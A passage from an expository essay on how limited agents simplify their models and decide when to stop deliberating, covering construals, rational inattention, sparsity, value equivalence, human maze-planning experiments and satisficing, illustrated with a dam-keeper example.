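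But Ng and colleagues, in a 2026 study that Ambuehl and colleagues describe, found that subjects also assumed, without any prompting, that the patients who went without the medicine had stronger immunity or a milder illness. With that variable in the model, the medicine can be effective even if both groups recover at the same rate. The data in the table can't rule this out, and outside the laboratory the subjects might well be right, because sicker people are often the ones who take medicine. To find out, somebody would have to decide who gets the medicine without regard to how ill they are, as the newcomer does with the gate when he can't see the rain.

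## Which details should a limited agent keep in its model?

The woman who took the supplement would have done better if she had left the marker out of her model, and she would not have had to monitor it. An agent with little memory or time can have reason to leave out even true and useful details to save effort. For such an agent, a detail is worth keeping only if the improvement in its choices outweighs the burden of representing the detail. Several theories make this comparison, and they differ mainly in what they count as the burden.

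### A price for each rule

A *construal* is the simplified version of a task that an agent forms in order to plan in it. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2022), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, start with a Markov decision process and a list of cause-and-effect relations, each of which assigns a probability φ to every possible next state. A construal c is any subset of the list. Multiplying the probabilities from the relations in the subset, and scaling the results to add up to one, gives a simplified transition table:

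P_c(s′ | s, a) ∝ product of φ(s′ | s, a) over all φ in c

The states, actions and utilities stay the same, so the agent still knows what it wants but may not foresee how its actions will affect it. It works out the best plan for the simplified task, π_c, and carries it out in the real one. The construal's *value of representation* is

VOR(c) = U(π_c) − |c|

where U(π_c) is the plan's expected utility in the real task and |c| is the number of relations in the construal.

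The agent computes the plan in the simple model, but the formula scores it in the true one. Ho and colleagues imagine somebody who pulls a coffee table across a living room after thinking about the table but not about the couch. The plan works perfectly in the model, and in the room they back into the couch. If the formula scored each plan in the model that produced it, the best model would be the one that left out every obstacle. (Ho and colleagues don't explain how an agent could find its best construal, which might take more work than planning with every relation included.)

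Suppose that opening the gate in heavy rain also floods a village downstream, which reduces the true payoff of opening it by 15, from 6 to −9. The keeper cares about the village, but his model may lack the rule that connects it with the gate. If he can't see the rain, shutting the gate is still worth 1, but opening it is now worth only 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × (−9) = 0.1.

Without the village rule in his model, he expects 4.6 from opening the gate, so he opens it and gets 0.1. With the rule, he keeps the gate shut and gets 1. The rule gains him 0.9, which is slightly less than the penalty of 1 for including it, so by this formula he should leave it out.

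If he can see the rain, the rule gains him nothing. He shuts the gate on light nights anyway. On heavy nights he opens it whether or not he has thought of the village, because −9 is still better than −20, so he averages 4.3 either way.

Knowing more about the rain can make the village rule worth more to him. Suppose he has a poor forecast, right three times in five. His probability of heavy rain is 0.39 after a forecast of heavy rain and 0.22 after a forecast of light rain. Without the village rule he opens the gate whenever this probability is above 0.19, so he always opens it and the forecast is useless to him. With the rule he opens it only above 6/17, or 0.35, so he follows the forecast, and his average payoff rises from 0.1 to 1.3. The rule is now worth 1.2, more than it was with no forecast. If the forecast is right four times in five, he follows it with or without the rule, so the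 rule is again worth nothing.

So far the keeper has always known that the dam can overflow. If he could leave that rule out too, and so believe that a shut gate always gives him a full lake, he would have four construals to choose from.

| Dangers in the model | True payoff, rain unseen | VOR | True payoff, rain seen | VOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Overflow only | 0.1 | −0.9 | 4.3 | 3.3 |
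| Village only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | −1 | 4.3 | 2.3 |

When the keeper can't see the rain, the best construal contains neither danger. A keeper who knows of neither shuts the gate, which happens to be right, while one who knows only that the dam can overflow opens it. The value of a rule therefore depends on the other rules in the model and on what the agent observes.

The result also shows how closely the formula fits a model to one task. If the chance of heavy rain rose to 0.4, opening the gate would become the better choice, but the keeper with neither danger in his model would go on shutting it. In a second version of the theory, Ho and colleagues let the agent change its construal as it goes along and penalize it only for the relations it adds, but the keeper would still need some reason to reconsider his model.

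### A price for each bit

Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, limits the flow of information from an agent's observations to its actions. *Rational inattention* measures this flow by *mutual information*, which is

I = Σ P(state) × P(action | state) × log₂[ P(action | state) ÷ P(action) ]

and comes out in bits. It is zero if the agent behaves the same way in every state. A keeper who opens the gate on every heavy night and no others uses 0.88 bits a night. (It would be a full bit if heavy and light rain were equally likely.) In one version of the theory the agent can use only so many bits, and in another it pays a price for each.

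Suppose the keeper has both dangers in his model, and each bit of attention takes 5 off his payoff. Watching the rain closely enough to be sure would raise his payoff by only 3.3 a night, from 1 to 4.3, before a deduction of 4.4 for attention. His best policy is to glance at the sky, which uses 0.18 bits and raises his payoff to 2.55 before a deduction of 0.9. He then opens the gate on 70 per cent of heavy nights and 18 per cent of light ones. *Random Discrete Adjustment* (2017) explains that choices become partly random in this way when gathering information reduces the payoff, and that under fairly simple assumptions they follow the *logit* formula, which econometricians already used to describe household choices. If each bit took more than about 25 off his payoff, the keeper wouldn't look at the sky at all and would keep the gate shut.

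Sims's theory has no penalty for knowing the village rule. The agent knows how every action turns out in every state, and is penalized only for finding out which state it is in. Of the keeper's three limits, this is closest to perception, whereas Ho and colleagues penalize representation. The two penalties can be combined. With an attention penalty of 5 per bit, a keeper without the village rule attends to the rain more closely than he should and ends up with 1.30 after the penalty is subtracted. With the rule he ends up with 1.65, so the rule is worth 0.35 to him.

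When there are several things to watch, bits have to be divided among them. Suppose the right number of turns of the wheel is the sum of three independent adjustments, for the rain, for the streams and for evaporation, and that these have variances of 16, 4 and 0.5. If the keeper has three bits with which to track all three, the smallest total squared error comes from spending two on the rain, one on the streams and none on evaporation. The general rule, *reverse water-filling*, is

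bits = ½ log₂(variance ÷ cut-off)

with no bits for anything whose variance is below the cut-off, which here is 1. *Choice at Finite Capacity* (2026) applies this rule to consumers. As capacity rises, the cut-off falls, and the agent starts to notice things it used to ignore.

In *Capacity-Constrained Continual Learning*, Wen, Precup and colleagues (2025) derive a similar rule for an agent's memory. Their agent predicts several hidden, changing quantities but can retain only a limited number of bits from its observations. The rule uses the variances of the agent's best estimates, so a quantity that leaves no trace in the observations gets no bits, however much it varies. A real agent also has to update its memory as it goes, without returning to the full record. Wen and colleagues prove that this restriction makes predictions no worse when the agent tracks only one quantity, and they give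 a condition under which the same holds for several. They assume throughout that the agent knows the rules by which the quantities change.

### Ignoring small things

Gabaix (2014), in *A Sparsity-Based Model of Bounded Rationality*, proposes an agent that builds a simplified model much as an economist does. It starts from a default, in which each variable typically has its expected value, and multiplies each departure from the default by an attention weight m between 0 and 1. It then acts as if the result were the truth. If the variables are independent and the best action is a sum of adjustments, as in the keeper's case, the agent chooses the weights that minimise

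½ Σ (1 − mᵢ)² × varianceᵢ + κ Σ mᵢ

The first part is the expected loss from inattention, and the second is a penalty on attention, scaled by κ. The solution is mᵢ = 1 − κ/varianceᵢ, or zero if that is negative. The result is *sparse*, meaning most weights are zero when most variables matter little.

With κ = 1, the keeper gives the rain a weight of 0.94, the streams 0.75 and evaporation none. A keeper with three bits would respond by the same fractions on average, because using two bits for the rain lets him follow 94 per cent of a change in it, and using one bit for the streams lets him follow 75 per cent. The two theories therefore predict the same average response here, but a keeper with limited bits also makes random errors.

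Sims's and Gabaix's theories make different predictions if the keeper needs only the total number of turns. In Sims's theory, he can use all three bits for the total, which gives an expected squared error of 0.32, compared with 2.5 if he tracks the adjustments separately. He then makes 98 per cent of the full adjustment for each of the three sources, whereas Gabaix's keeper still ignores evaporation. Sims's keeper can do this because the theory limits how much information he can carry but not the arithmetic needed to work out the total.

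Gabaix thinks that people attend to some sources of information more than others. Suppose, for example, that somebody gives a weight of 0.9 to wage growth and 0.5 to inflation. If both are 4 percentage points above normal, real wages are growing no faster than usual, but she perceives them as growing 0.9 × 4 − 0.5 × 4 = 1.6 points faster. If she is told the real figure, the illusion disappears. Sims's theory predicts no illusion in either case. Gabaix counts this dependence on framing in favour of sparsity, which is reasonable for a theory of what people do. Sparsity is less attractive as advice, because the agent's choice depends on which variables somebody happened to list.

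### Keeping only what changes the choice

Reverse water-filling gives more bits to quantities that vary more, which makes sense only if errors of the same size do the same harm. The keeper only has to decide whether to open the gate, so he doesn't need to reconstruct the night's weather. *Support sufficiency as action-sufficient compression* (2026) judges a compressed record by how much the agent loses when it uses the record to choose actions. To avoid any loss, the record only needs to preserve the distinctions that change which policy is best. If there are ten kinds of night, and the gate is best open on four and shut on six, one yes-or-no entry is enough.

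*Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026) applies the same idea to an agent that must sort every possible history into K memory states, and examines how small its worst-case loss can be. With two states the keeper loses nothing, but with one he must treat all nights alike. He then loses up to 6 on a light night if he opens the gate, or up to 11 on a heavy night if he shuts it. By this standard he should open it, although we saw that shutting it is better on average. So even theorists who agree to judge a memory by its effect on decisions can recommend opposite actions, depending on whether they want to minimize average or worst-case loss.

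Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, ask a model to get values right. Their agent plans by repeatedly calculating, for a policy π and a function v that gives each state a value,

(T_π v)(s) = expected value of [ r + γ v(s′) ]

where r is the reward and γ the discount factor, as before. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same answer for every policy and function in those sets.

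Suppose the lake will be low, middling or high in the morning, with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and that these levels are worth 4, 7 and 10. A model in which the lake is always middling is wrong six mornings out of ten, but it gives the correct expected value of 7. If the keeper also needs the chance that the lake is low, this model gives 0 instead of 0.3. Any model that gets both numbers right must have all three probabilities right. Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies and functions can only shrink the class of equivalent models, until only the true model is left. This fits the finding of Richens and colleagues that an agent with a wide enough range of goals must know the transitions accurately.

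If the keeper can see the rain, his best construal leaves out the village, because the village doesn't affect his choice. A value-equivalent model, however, has to give the right value for opening the gate on a night of heavy rain, which is −9. It can do this either by including the village or by subtracting 15 from the reward for opening the gate in heavy rain.

In this theory, equivalent models are equally good for planning with the chosen policies and functions, so the agent can pick the simplest. The agent's limits restrict the models it can hold, but they also reduce what a model has to get right, because the model needs to be equivalent only for the policies and functions that the agent can represent. Grimm and colleagues tested whether training a model to get values right helps when its capacity is small. On several simple tasks, such as moving through four rooms, they compared these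 value-based models with models of the same capacity trained to predict the next state. Agents that planned with the value-based models did better, especially when capacity was smallest. In some of these tests, however, they supplied the true value functions of randomly generated policies, which an agent still learning about its world would not have. In others they used functions drawn from those the agent could represent, and value-based models still did much better.

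### Who sets the price?

Each theory needs a measure of effort or capacity, and the theorist usually chooses it. Ho and colleagues say other measures are possible, but their formula subtracts one unit of utility for each relation in the model. In their mazes each step also subtracts one unit, so thinking about an obstacle lowers utility as much as walking one square. The keeper's unit of utility is arbitrary. If he multiplied all his utilities by ten, he would make the same choices among gates and gauges, but the village rule would gain him 9 instead of 0.9, which would outweigh the penalty of 1. The total penalty also depends on how he counts relations. "Opening the gate in heavy rain floods the village" is one relation, but it becomes two if he first works out how far the river will rise.

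In Gabaix's theory, the form of the attention cost determines whether the agent ignores any variables. This cost can be fixed for each variable the agent considers, or it can grow in proportion to the weight m or to its square. With κ = 1 in each case, the keeper's weights are as follows.

| Adjustment | Variance | Fixed fee | Proportional to m | Proportional to m² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 16 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
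| Streams | 4 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Evaporation | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |

All three forms rank the variables in the same order, but under the last one the keeper gives some attention to everything. Gabaix recommends the middle form because only that form lets the agent ignore small things without sudden jumps in its behaviour. He admits that neuroscience hasn't settled what the cost is, and mentions working memory, mental effort and fatigue as candidates. Average behaviour may not settle it either, because Gabaix proves that in simple problems a crowd of people who each have a fixed cost can behave on average just like one person with a proportional cost, if their fixed costs vary in the right way.

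*Attention elasticities and invariant information costs* (2021) attributes the popularity of bits largely to the fact that they make the mathematics tractable, and studies a wider family of costs. Wen and colleagues give the same reason for limiting the average information in memory instead of the number of bits it can physically hold, although they add that the two limits nearly agree at large scale. *Entropy-Regularized Inference* (2025) observes that most applications assume a cost in bits, and derives that cost from a coherence requirement on how predictions are scored. Anyone who accepts the requirement has a reason to use bits, but the derivation doesn't show that bits measure the effort of a person or a machine.

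The standard theory sometimes clearly understates how much information an agent has to read. Suppose that heavy and light rain are equally likely, and that each day a coin toss decides whether turning the wheel left opens the gate or shuts it. A label shows which. The keeper wants the gate open in heavy rain and shut in light rain, so he has to read both the rain and the label, each of which carries one bit. The standard theory counts only one bit in total, because the direction he turns the wheel carries only one bit about the two together. *Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics* (2025) points out that the usual measure overlooks this. It replaces that measure with an average of two terms, using a weight the theorist chooses. The terms are the usual measure and the dependence between label and rain once the action is known.

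With a fixed limit on bits, multiplying all the utilities by the same number leaves the best policy unchanged. This avoids the problem with units and gives a testable prediction. *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (2025) treats Sims's fixed limit as one case of a broader class of capacity-constrained models. If the keeper's limit were 0.18 bits and all his stakes doubled, he would still open the gate on 70 per cent of heavy nights. If instead each bit reduced his utility by 5, doubling the stakes would make him look harder and open it on 91 per cent. In Ambuehl and Thysen's experiment, tripling the stakes made no difference to how well people detected a wrong model. That fits a fixed limit better than a loss of utility per bit, though some subjects may not have known how to check.

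Each detail a limited agent keeps in its model takes up resources it could have used for something else. Tamborski and Abel (2025), in *Memory Allocation in Resource-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, measured this trade-off. They gave a simulated agent 500 units of memory to divide between its model of a small world and its plan for reaching a goal there. Each remembered transition and each step of the branching plan took up one unit. The agent did best with a roughly even split, because it needed enough memory for planning to plan as far as a goal and enough for the model to know the way. It chose at random which transitions to remember, so an agent that chose well might have needed less memory for its model.

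In a second experiment, Tamborski and Abel divided a small neural network between knowledge useful across tasks and knowledge about the current task. The agent earned a reward of about 0.2 per step with an even split, and about 0.3 when only a tenth of the network held the lasting knowledge. With a much larger network, it earned about 0.3 under every split, so the division mattered only when memory was short. They leave open what a "unit" of memory should be, and counting a remembered transition and a step of a plan as one unit each is itself a choice about how much memory each uses.

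## Which details do people keep when they plan?

Ho and colleagues tested their theory of construals by having people navigate mazes. Each obstacle represents one rule, which is that anyone who tries to move into it stays where they are. If people choose their construals by the theory's standard, weighing the quality of the plan against the number of rules, they should be well aware of some obstacles and hardly notice others, and the theory should predict which ones.

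### Twelve mazes

In the first experiment, 161 people each steered a blue circle through twelve mazes on a screen. Each maze was an 11-by-11 grid with a goal, seven obstacles and a cross-shaped wall in the middle. Only the cross stayed the same from one maze to the next, so people had to plan a new route every time. After each maze, they rated how aware they had been of each obstacle on an eight-point scale, which the researchers rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

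A maze with seven obstacles has 2⁷ = 128 possible construals, from one with no obstacles to one with all seven. Ho and colleagues computed the best plan for every construal, ran it in the real maze and scored the result. They assumed that people nearly always pick the highest-scoring construal, and that a construal scoring one unit lower is about 22,000 times less likely to be picked. To predict how aware people will be of an obstacle, they added up the probabilities of all the construals that contain it. They call the theory *value-guided construal*.

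An obstacle whose predicted probability was one standard deviation higher got a rating 0.133 higher, which is nearly one point on the original scale. Ho and colleagues also split the 84 obstacles at a half, first by the model's probability and then by average rating. The two splits agreed so often that chance would produce that much agreement less than twice in a million tries.

Ratings given after a trial are an indirect measure of what people planned with, because people may notice an obstacle only as they steer past it. In a second experiment, with 162 people, the obstacles vanished at the first move, so people had to plan the whole route beforehand. On half the trials, the researchers stopped people after two steps and asked for the ratings then. The coefficient was 0.115 on the full trials and 0.106 on the short ones, so most of the effect was present before people had moved more than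 two steps.

### An obstacle far from the path

In an ordinary maze, many of the obstacles that matter for planning are close to the best path, so somebody who remembered only what they had passed would give much the same ratings as somebody with a good construal. Ho and colleagues designed four "critical" mazes to tell the two apart. Suppose there are two ways round the cross, and an obstacle blocks the shorter one near its far end. A good planner never goes near that obstacle but has to consider it to choose the longer way.

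In these mazes, 78 people took a memory test instead of giving ratings. They saw a green obstacle and a yellow one and had to say which one had been in the maze. The coefficient for accuracy was 0.648, so the odds of a correct answer were about 1.9 times as high for an obstacle with a predicted probability one standard deviation higher. Another 78 people rated their awareness as before, and the coefficient for their ratings was 0.175.

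Some obstacles might be easier to remember because of their shape or position, even for people who aren't planning. To check this, Ho and colleagues gave the memory test to two groups who had not planned. One group of 88 watched for a red dot while looking at each maze for as long as an earlier participant had studied it. The other group of 80 followed a trail of crumbs along an earlier participant's path. Controlling for these groups' answers lowered the coefficient for accuracy only slightly, from 0.648 to 0.58, but lowered the coefficient for awareness ratings from 0.175 to 0.054. Much of the pattern in the ratings therefore also appears in people who did not plan, so the memory test is better evidence that planning matters.

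### Ten other explanations

People could also become more aware of some obstacles than others without choosing a construal. If they mentally tried out routes through the full maze, starting with the most promising, they would run into some obstacles repeatedly and others never. Ho and colleagues ran two search algorithms that work this way and counted how often each algorithm ran into each obstacle. They also used eight other predictors, including the obstacle's distance from the start, the goal and the path the person took, and how close it was to a bottleneck between two parts of the maze.

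They put all of these predictors and value-guided construal into one statistical model. Then they removed one predictor at a time and measured how much the fit worsened using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which penalises extra parameters. A larger increase in AIC means the other predictors were less able to make up for the missing one.

| What people did | AIC increase without value-guided construal | AIC increase without distance to the path taken |
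|---|---|---|
| Rated awareness, original mazes | 499 | 1080 |
| Rated awareness, obstacles hidden during moves | 280 | 508 |
| Rated awareness, critical mazes | 484 | 72 |
| Recalled obstacles, critical mazes | 112 | 6 |

Distance to the path mattered more than value-guided construal in the original mazes, but much less in the critical mazes. The critical mazes are the fairer test because they were designed to separate relevance from distance, but there were only four of them. The search algorithms contributed almost nothing in any of these four comparisons.

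In two further experiments, the obstacles stayed hidden until people moved the mouse over them, so the researchers could see what people looked up while they planned. One experiment used the original mazes, with 167 people, and the other used the critical mazes, with 179. In both, people were more likely to uncover the obstacles to which the model gave a high probability, and they looked at them for longer.

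### Attention spills over

In value-guided construal, being next to an important obstacle does not make another obstacle more likely to be kept. Da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues (2026), in *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, suspected that in people it does. Psychologists often compare visual attention to a spotlight, which also lights up whatever is near its target. The researchers reanalysed the ratings from the first two experiments and ran a new one in the laboratory. In the new experiment, 35 people had six seconds to plan a route past six obstacles while keeping their eyes on the centre of the screen, which an eye tracker checked.

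The researchers predicted people's awareness of each obstacle from their awareness of the others, which they ranked from nearest to furthest. In the original mazes, the two nearest obstacles had coefficients of 0.26 and 0.29, and the two furthest had −0.13 each. So people who were aware of one obstacle were probably also aware of the ones beside it, and less aware of distant ones. In the laboratory, the coefficient was 0.19 for the nearest obstacle and −0.29 for the furthest. The pattern remained after the researchers allowed for the predictions of value-guided construal, and it disappeared when they shuffled the ranks.

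One of the paper's reviewers suggested an alternative to the spotlight explanation. People might automatically trace a route through the maze in their minds, with their attention spreading out from it, which would also make them aware of obstacles in clusters. Da Silva Castanheira and colleagues replied that people often noticed obstacles far from the route they took, but accepted that they couldn't definitively rule out automatic tracing.

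If attention spreads to neighbours, people should find it easier to pick out the relevant obstacles when these are all together. The researchers measured this with the index

(relevance on the left − relevance on the right) ÷ (relevance on the left + relevance on the right)

where relevance is the sum of the probabilities that value-guided construal gives to the obstacles on that side. A maze with twice as much on the left as on the right scores 1/3. The more one-sided the maze was, the more closely people's ratings followed the model. The coefficient for this interaction was only 0.01, but the effect appeared in all three sets of data, and it didn't matter which side was the relevant one. Dividing the mazes into top and bottom gave no consistent result. People also solved one-sided mazes slightly faster and kept closer to the best path.

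Da Silva Castanheira and colleagues built the spotlight into the theory by averaging each obstacle's probability with the mean probability of its neighbours within three squares. Suppose the original model gives an obstacle 0.1 and its two neighbours 0.9 and 0.7. The neighbours' mean is 0.8, so the new prediction is (0.1 + 0.8) ÷ 2 = 0.45. An important obstacle among unimportant ones loses probability in the same way. The new model fitted the ratings better in all three datasets. In the laboratory data, the improvement came entirely from the mazes with relevant obstacles on both sides, and the original model did better in the one-sided mazes.

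This revision describes what people do but doesn't explain why. It computes the ideal construal and then blurs it, so it still depends on finding the ideal construal.

### Some people spill more than others

Da Silva Castanheira and colleagues summarised each person's spillover by the slope of the coefficients from the nearest obstacle to the furthest. The average slope was −0.08, with a standard deviation of 0.04, and some people's slopes were close to flat. People with steeper slopes also gave more varied ratings, reporting high awareness of some obstacles and little of others. The correlation between slope and variance ranged from −0.35 to −0.51 across the three datasets. The researchers take this as a sign that a strong spotlight goes with a sparser construal. The correlation might partly reflect how people use a rating scale, since someone who rates nearly every obstacle the same leaves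 little variation for neighbouring obstacles to predict.

Some people also concentrated on one side of the maze whether or not that was a good idea. In the laboratory, people who did this in one-sided mazes tended to do it in balanced ones too, with a correlation of 0.88, so their focus on one side seems to be a habit rather than a response to the maze.

These departures from the ideal construal did not visibly hurt people's performance. People were even faster on trials where their ratings fitted value-guided construal worse. This surprised Da Silva Castanheira and colleagues, who suggest that features such as one-sidedness affect both speed and awareness. The mazes were also easy enough that people solved 95 per cent of them within 20 seconds and with few wasted moves, so a poor construal had little chance to hurt their performance.

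People may also keep a poor construal because changing it takes effort. *Rational Simplification and Rigidity in Human Planning* reports two studies, with 377 and 294 adults, in which people could choose between different families of simplified representations. A model in which people avoid both complexity and switching accounted for their good and bad choices and their reaction times. Reluctance to switch could also make the keeper continue shutting the gate once heavy rain has become common.

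### The paradox of choosing a construal

Ho and colleagues could score all 128 construals of a maze because a computer did the work. With twenty obstacles there would be over a million. Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, point out that scoring even one construal exactly requires running its plan in the real maze, with every obstacle in place. So finding the best simplification takes more work than planning without simplifying.

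The keeper has the same problem with the village downstream. The rule about the village may not be worth including, but to find that out he has to work out what opening the gate does to the village, which requires using the rule.

Ho and colleagues say that their procedure sets a standard and is not meant to describe how people think. People might instead learn from experience which kinds of detail tend to matter. Chen and colleagues object that such learning doesn't carry over easily to a new task, and the people in these experiments had never seen the mazes before.

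### Adding obstacles just in time

Chen and colleagues propose a *just-in-time model*, in which a person starts planning with almost nothing in mind and adds an obstacle only when it gets in the way, without ever scoring a construal.

In a maze, the person starts with a model that contains only the start, the goal and the central cross. She uses it to plan a path to the goal, then follows the path in her imagination. Before each imagined step, she looks at the next square on the screen. If it is free, she takes the step. If it contains an obstacle, she adds the obstacle to her model and plans a new path from the square she has reached. She may forget an obstacle that hasn't mattered for a while. Her construal is whatever she still has in mind when she reaches the goal.

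This takes a single simulation, although she may have to replan several times along the way. The planning is partly random, so the researchers ran the model many times on each maze. Their prediction for each obstacle was the share of runs in which the simulated planner ended with that obstacle in mind.

They compared these predictions with those of value-guided construal on Ho and colleagues' data, using the version in which the agent revises its construal as it goes. For each experiment, the table gives the correlation with people's behaviour and, in brackets, the root-mean-square error, which measures the typical gap between predicted and observed proportions.

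| Experiment | What people did | Just-in-time | Value-guided construal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1C | Recalled obstacles in the critical mazes | 0.95 (0.08) | 0.93 (0.10) |
| 1D | Uncovered obstacles in the original mazes | 0.88 (0.18) | 0.65 (0.40) |
| 1E | Uncovered obstacles in the critical mazes | 0.95 (0.14) | 0.74 (0.29) |

Experiment 1C hardly separates the two models, because their predictions for it correlate with each other at 0.95. The gap is much wider in 1D and 1E, but there people couldn't see an obstacle until they moved the mouse over it. They couldn't tell in advance which obstacles were relevant, so it made sense to check the squares along a likely route, much as the just-in-time model does. These two experiments are therefore good evidence about how people look for hidden obstacles, but weaker evidence about how they plan when the whole maze is in view.

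### Where the two models disagree

Suppose two routes look equally good at the start, but an obstacle blocks one of them further on. Value-guided construal always includes that obstacle, while the just-in-time model includes it only if the imagined path happens to start along the blocked route. Under that model, about half of people should remember the obstacle.

The models differ here because they make different assumptions about what happens when a plan fails. In value-guided construal, a planner who leaves out an obstacle may keep pushing against it forever, so the omission can be disastrous. In the just-in-time model, the planner sees the obstacle before taking the step and plans again. In 40 randomly generated mazes, Chen and colleagues found that their just-in-time model included fewer obstacles on average than value-guided construal. In one maze, the best construal under Ho and colleagues'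 formula included every obstacle, while the just-in-time model included only about half.

They then scored each method by the length of its path, the amount of searching it did and the number of obstacles it kept, and varied the penalties for searching and remembering. The just-in-time model did best under most combinations of penalties. Value-guided construal did better when there was no penalty for searching and a low one for remembering. When the penalty was high for searching and low for remembering, including every obstacle from the start did best, presumably because it avoids replanning.

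The other disagreement is about obstacles that change the path but not the result. Chen and colleagues tested it with a different task, in which a ball drops through a set of obstacles and people predict which of five buckets it will land in. Some obstacles were certain to deflect the ball, but it would have landed in the same bucket without them. Others had an even chance of being in the ball's way, but would change where it landed if it hit them. Value-guided construal implies that people should remember the second kind better, because only those affect the answer. The just-in-time model implies the opposite, because every simulation includes the first kind.

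The 50 participants remembered the first kind better. Their memory correlated at 0.84 with the just-in-time model's predictions and at −0.65 with value-guided construal's. Chen and colleagues had fixed both models' settings in an earlier experiment, so they couldn't adjust the settings to fit this result.

This result counts less directly against Ho and colleagues' original theory, which is about choosing actions. Nobody had to steer the ball, so Chen and colleagues had to adapt the theory by scoring a construal on how well it predicted where the ball would land. The result still illustrates the paradox. To discover that a bounce doesn't change which bucket the ball lands in, people have to follow the ball through the bounce, which means thinking about the obstacle that the best construal leaves out.

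Another of their experiments supports using memory to infer what people simulated. They gave 100 people scenes with a pair of teleporters, which move the ball from an entrance to an exit. Swapping the entrance and exit barely changed the picture but sent the ball along a different path. People correctly recalled the obstacles on the ball's path 69 per cent of the time and the others no better than chance, a difference that the look of the scene alone can't explain.

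### Obstacles out of sight

The just-in-time model depends on two features of these tasks. An obstacle affects only what touches it, so looking one square ahead is enough to find it. The whole scene also stays in view while people plan, so checking the next square takes almost no effort.

The keeper has neither advantage. If he imagines opening the gate, he sees the lake fall and the river rise just below the dam, and nothing in that scene reminds him of the village. He would think of it only if he imagined following the water downstream, and he would need to know the valley well, because he can't see the village from the dam. Chen and colleagues suggest that people might search their memory or a mental picture the way they search a screen, but they haven't tested this. They also expect that in familiar places people use what they have learned to choose some details in advance. For example,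 a keeper who has flooded the village once may think of it whenever he goes to open the gate.

The experimenters also told people the goal and gave them four arrow keys to reach it, or pointed out the ball whose path they had to predict. The obstacles were few and stood still. People therefore had to choose which rules to keep from a short list, with the goal variable and the instruments already settled. The keeper, by contrast, has to decide for himself that the level of the lake is what matters and that the gate is the thing to move.

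## When should an agent stop working out consequences and act?

Even after the keeper settles on a model, he can't work through every possible gate schedule before the storm arrives. (Calculating longer wouldn't reveal any consequences that his model leaves out.) He needs a way to decide which consequences to work out and when to stop.

### Taking the first good enough option

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon suggested that agents simplify choices by sorting outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones, with the agent's *aspiration level* as the boundary. The agent examines options one at a time and takes the first one sure to reach this level. Simon soon afterwards named this *satisficing*.

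The keeper might look for a schedule that leaves the lake at least four fifths full at the end of the month and always keeps the water at least a foot below the top. Simon allowed a separate level for each goal variable, so the keeper doesn't have to decide how much water a little extra safety is worth. Tinbergen's fixed targets spared policymakers the same kind of decision, although his targets were exact values and Simon's levels are minimums.

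This can greatly reduce the number of consequences an agent has to work out. Simon took two positions from the middle of a chess game and estimated that there were about 10²⁴ legal ways to play the next sixteen moves, eight for each player. He then looked only for a move that led to a clearly won position whatever the opponent did, and had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play. This was a rough trial, and Simon pointed out that the method works only in games where enough of the winning positions are easy to recognise as winning.

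A fixed level could leave the agent with no acceptable option, or with so many that the first one it finds is a poor choice. Simon therefore let the level rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find. An agent can also respond to failure by looking for new kinds of option. For example, if no schedule for the gate is good enough, the keeper can ask the farmers to take less water. In Simon's terms, an agent is more persistent the more it widens its search instead of lowering its level.

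### When is "good enough" the best policy?

In some cases satisficing is exactly what an agent that maximised its expected payoff would do. Suppose each schedule has a value between 0 and 1, with every value in that range equally likely, and that working out the value of one schedule costs the keeper 0.02 in lost time. He has found a schedule worth t. The next one beats it with probability 1 − t, and when it does, it is better by (1 − t)/2 on average. He should go on until the expected improvement is no more than the cost:

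(1 − t)² ÷ 2 = 0.02

This gives t = 0.8. One schedule in five is better than that, so he will work out five on average. The one he accepts will be worth 0.9 on average, or 0.8 after subtracting 0.1 for the search.

If he sets his aspiration level somewhere else, he does worse, but how much worse depends on the direction of the mistake.

| Aspiration level | Schedules worked out, on average | Value of the one accepted, on average | Value after search costs |
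|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.995 | −1.0 |

A keeper who is too easily pleased loses a little, while a perfectionist can lose more than the best schedule is worth.

Simon worked out a similar rule for someone who is selling a house and gets offers day by day. The lowest price the seller should accept today is the price he can expect if he refuses today's offers and chooses well from then on. The keeper's 0.8 is likewise what he expects to end up with if he goes on searching. But as Simon noted, the seller can calculate his lowest price only if he knows almost everything about the offers he will get later.

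Without that knowledge, the keeper's level of 0.8 may be badly wrong. If no schedule is worth more than 0.5, he will search forever, when he should accept any schedule worth at least 0.36. If values run up to 10, he will usually take the first schedule he looks at and average about 5.4, when he could average 9.4 by holding out for a better one.

There may be no right aspiration level. Suppose he is 99 per cent sure that values run from 0 to 1, but thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that they run from 0 to 10. He should take a first schedule worth 0.9, because finding it makes the wider range even less likely. But he should reject a first schedule worth 1.5, because he would then know that much better ones exist. If he had fixed an aspiration level in advance, he could not accept the worse schedule and reject the better one.

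Simon's seller deals with his ignorance without calculating probabilities. He asks a high price, watches the offers, and adjusts the price until somebody meets it. Simon claimed only that people can do this and find the results good enough. He thought agents usually don't know the costs of searching, so one can't say how persistent they should be without assuming knowledge they lack.

### What is a calculation worth?

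The keeper's test for another schedule applies to thinking in general. *Do the Right Thing*, a 1991 book by Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, treats a computation as an action, with a benefit and a cost like any other. The *value of computation* is

expected payoff of the action chosen after computing − expected payoff of acting now − cost of delay

and the agent should think further only if this is positive.

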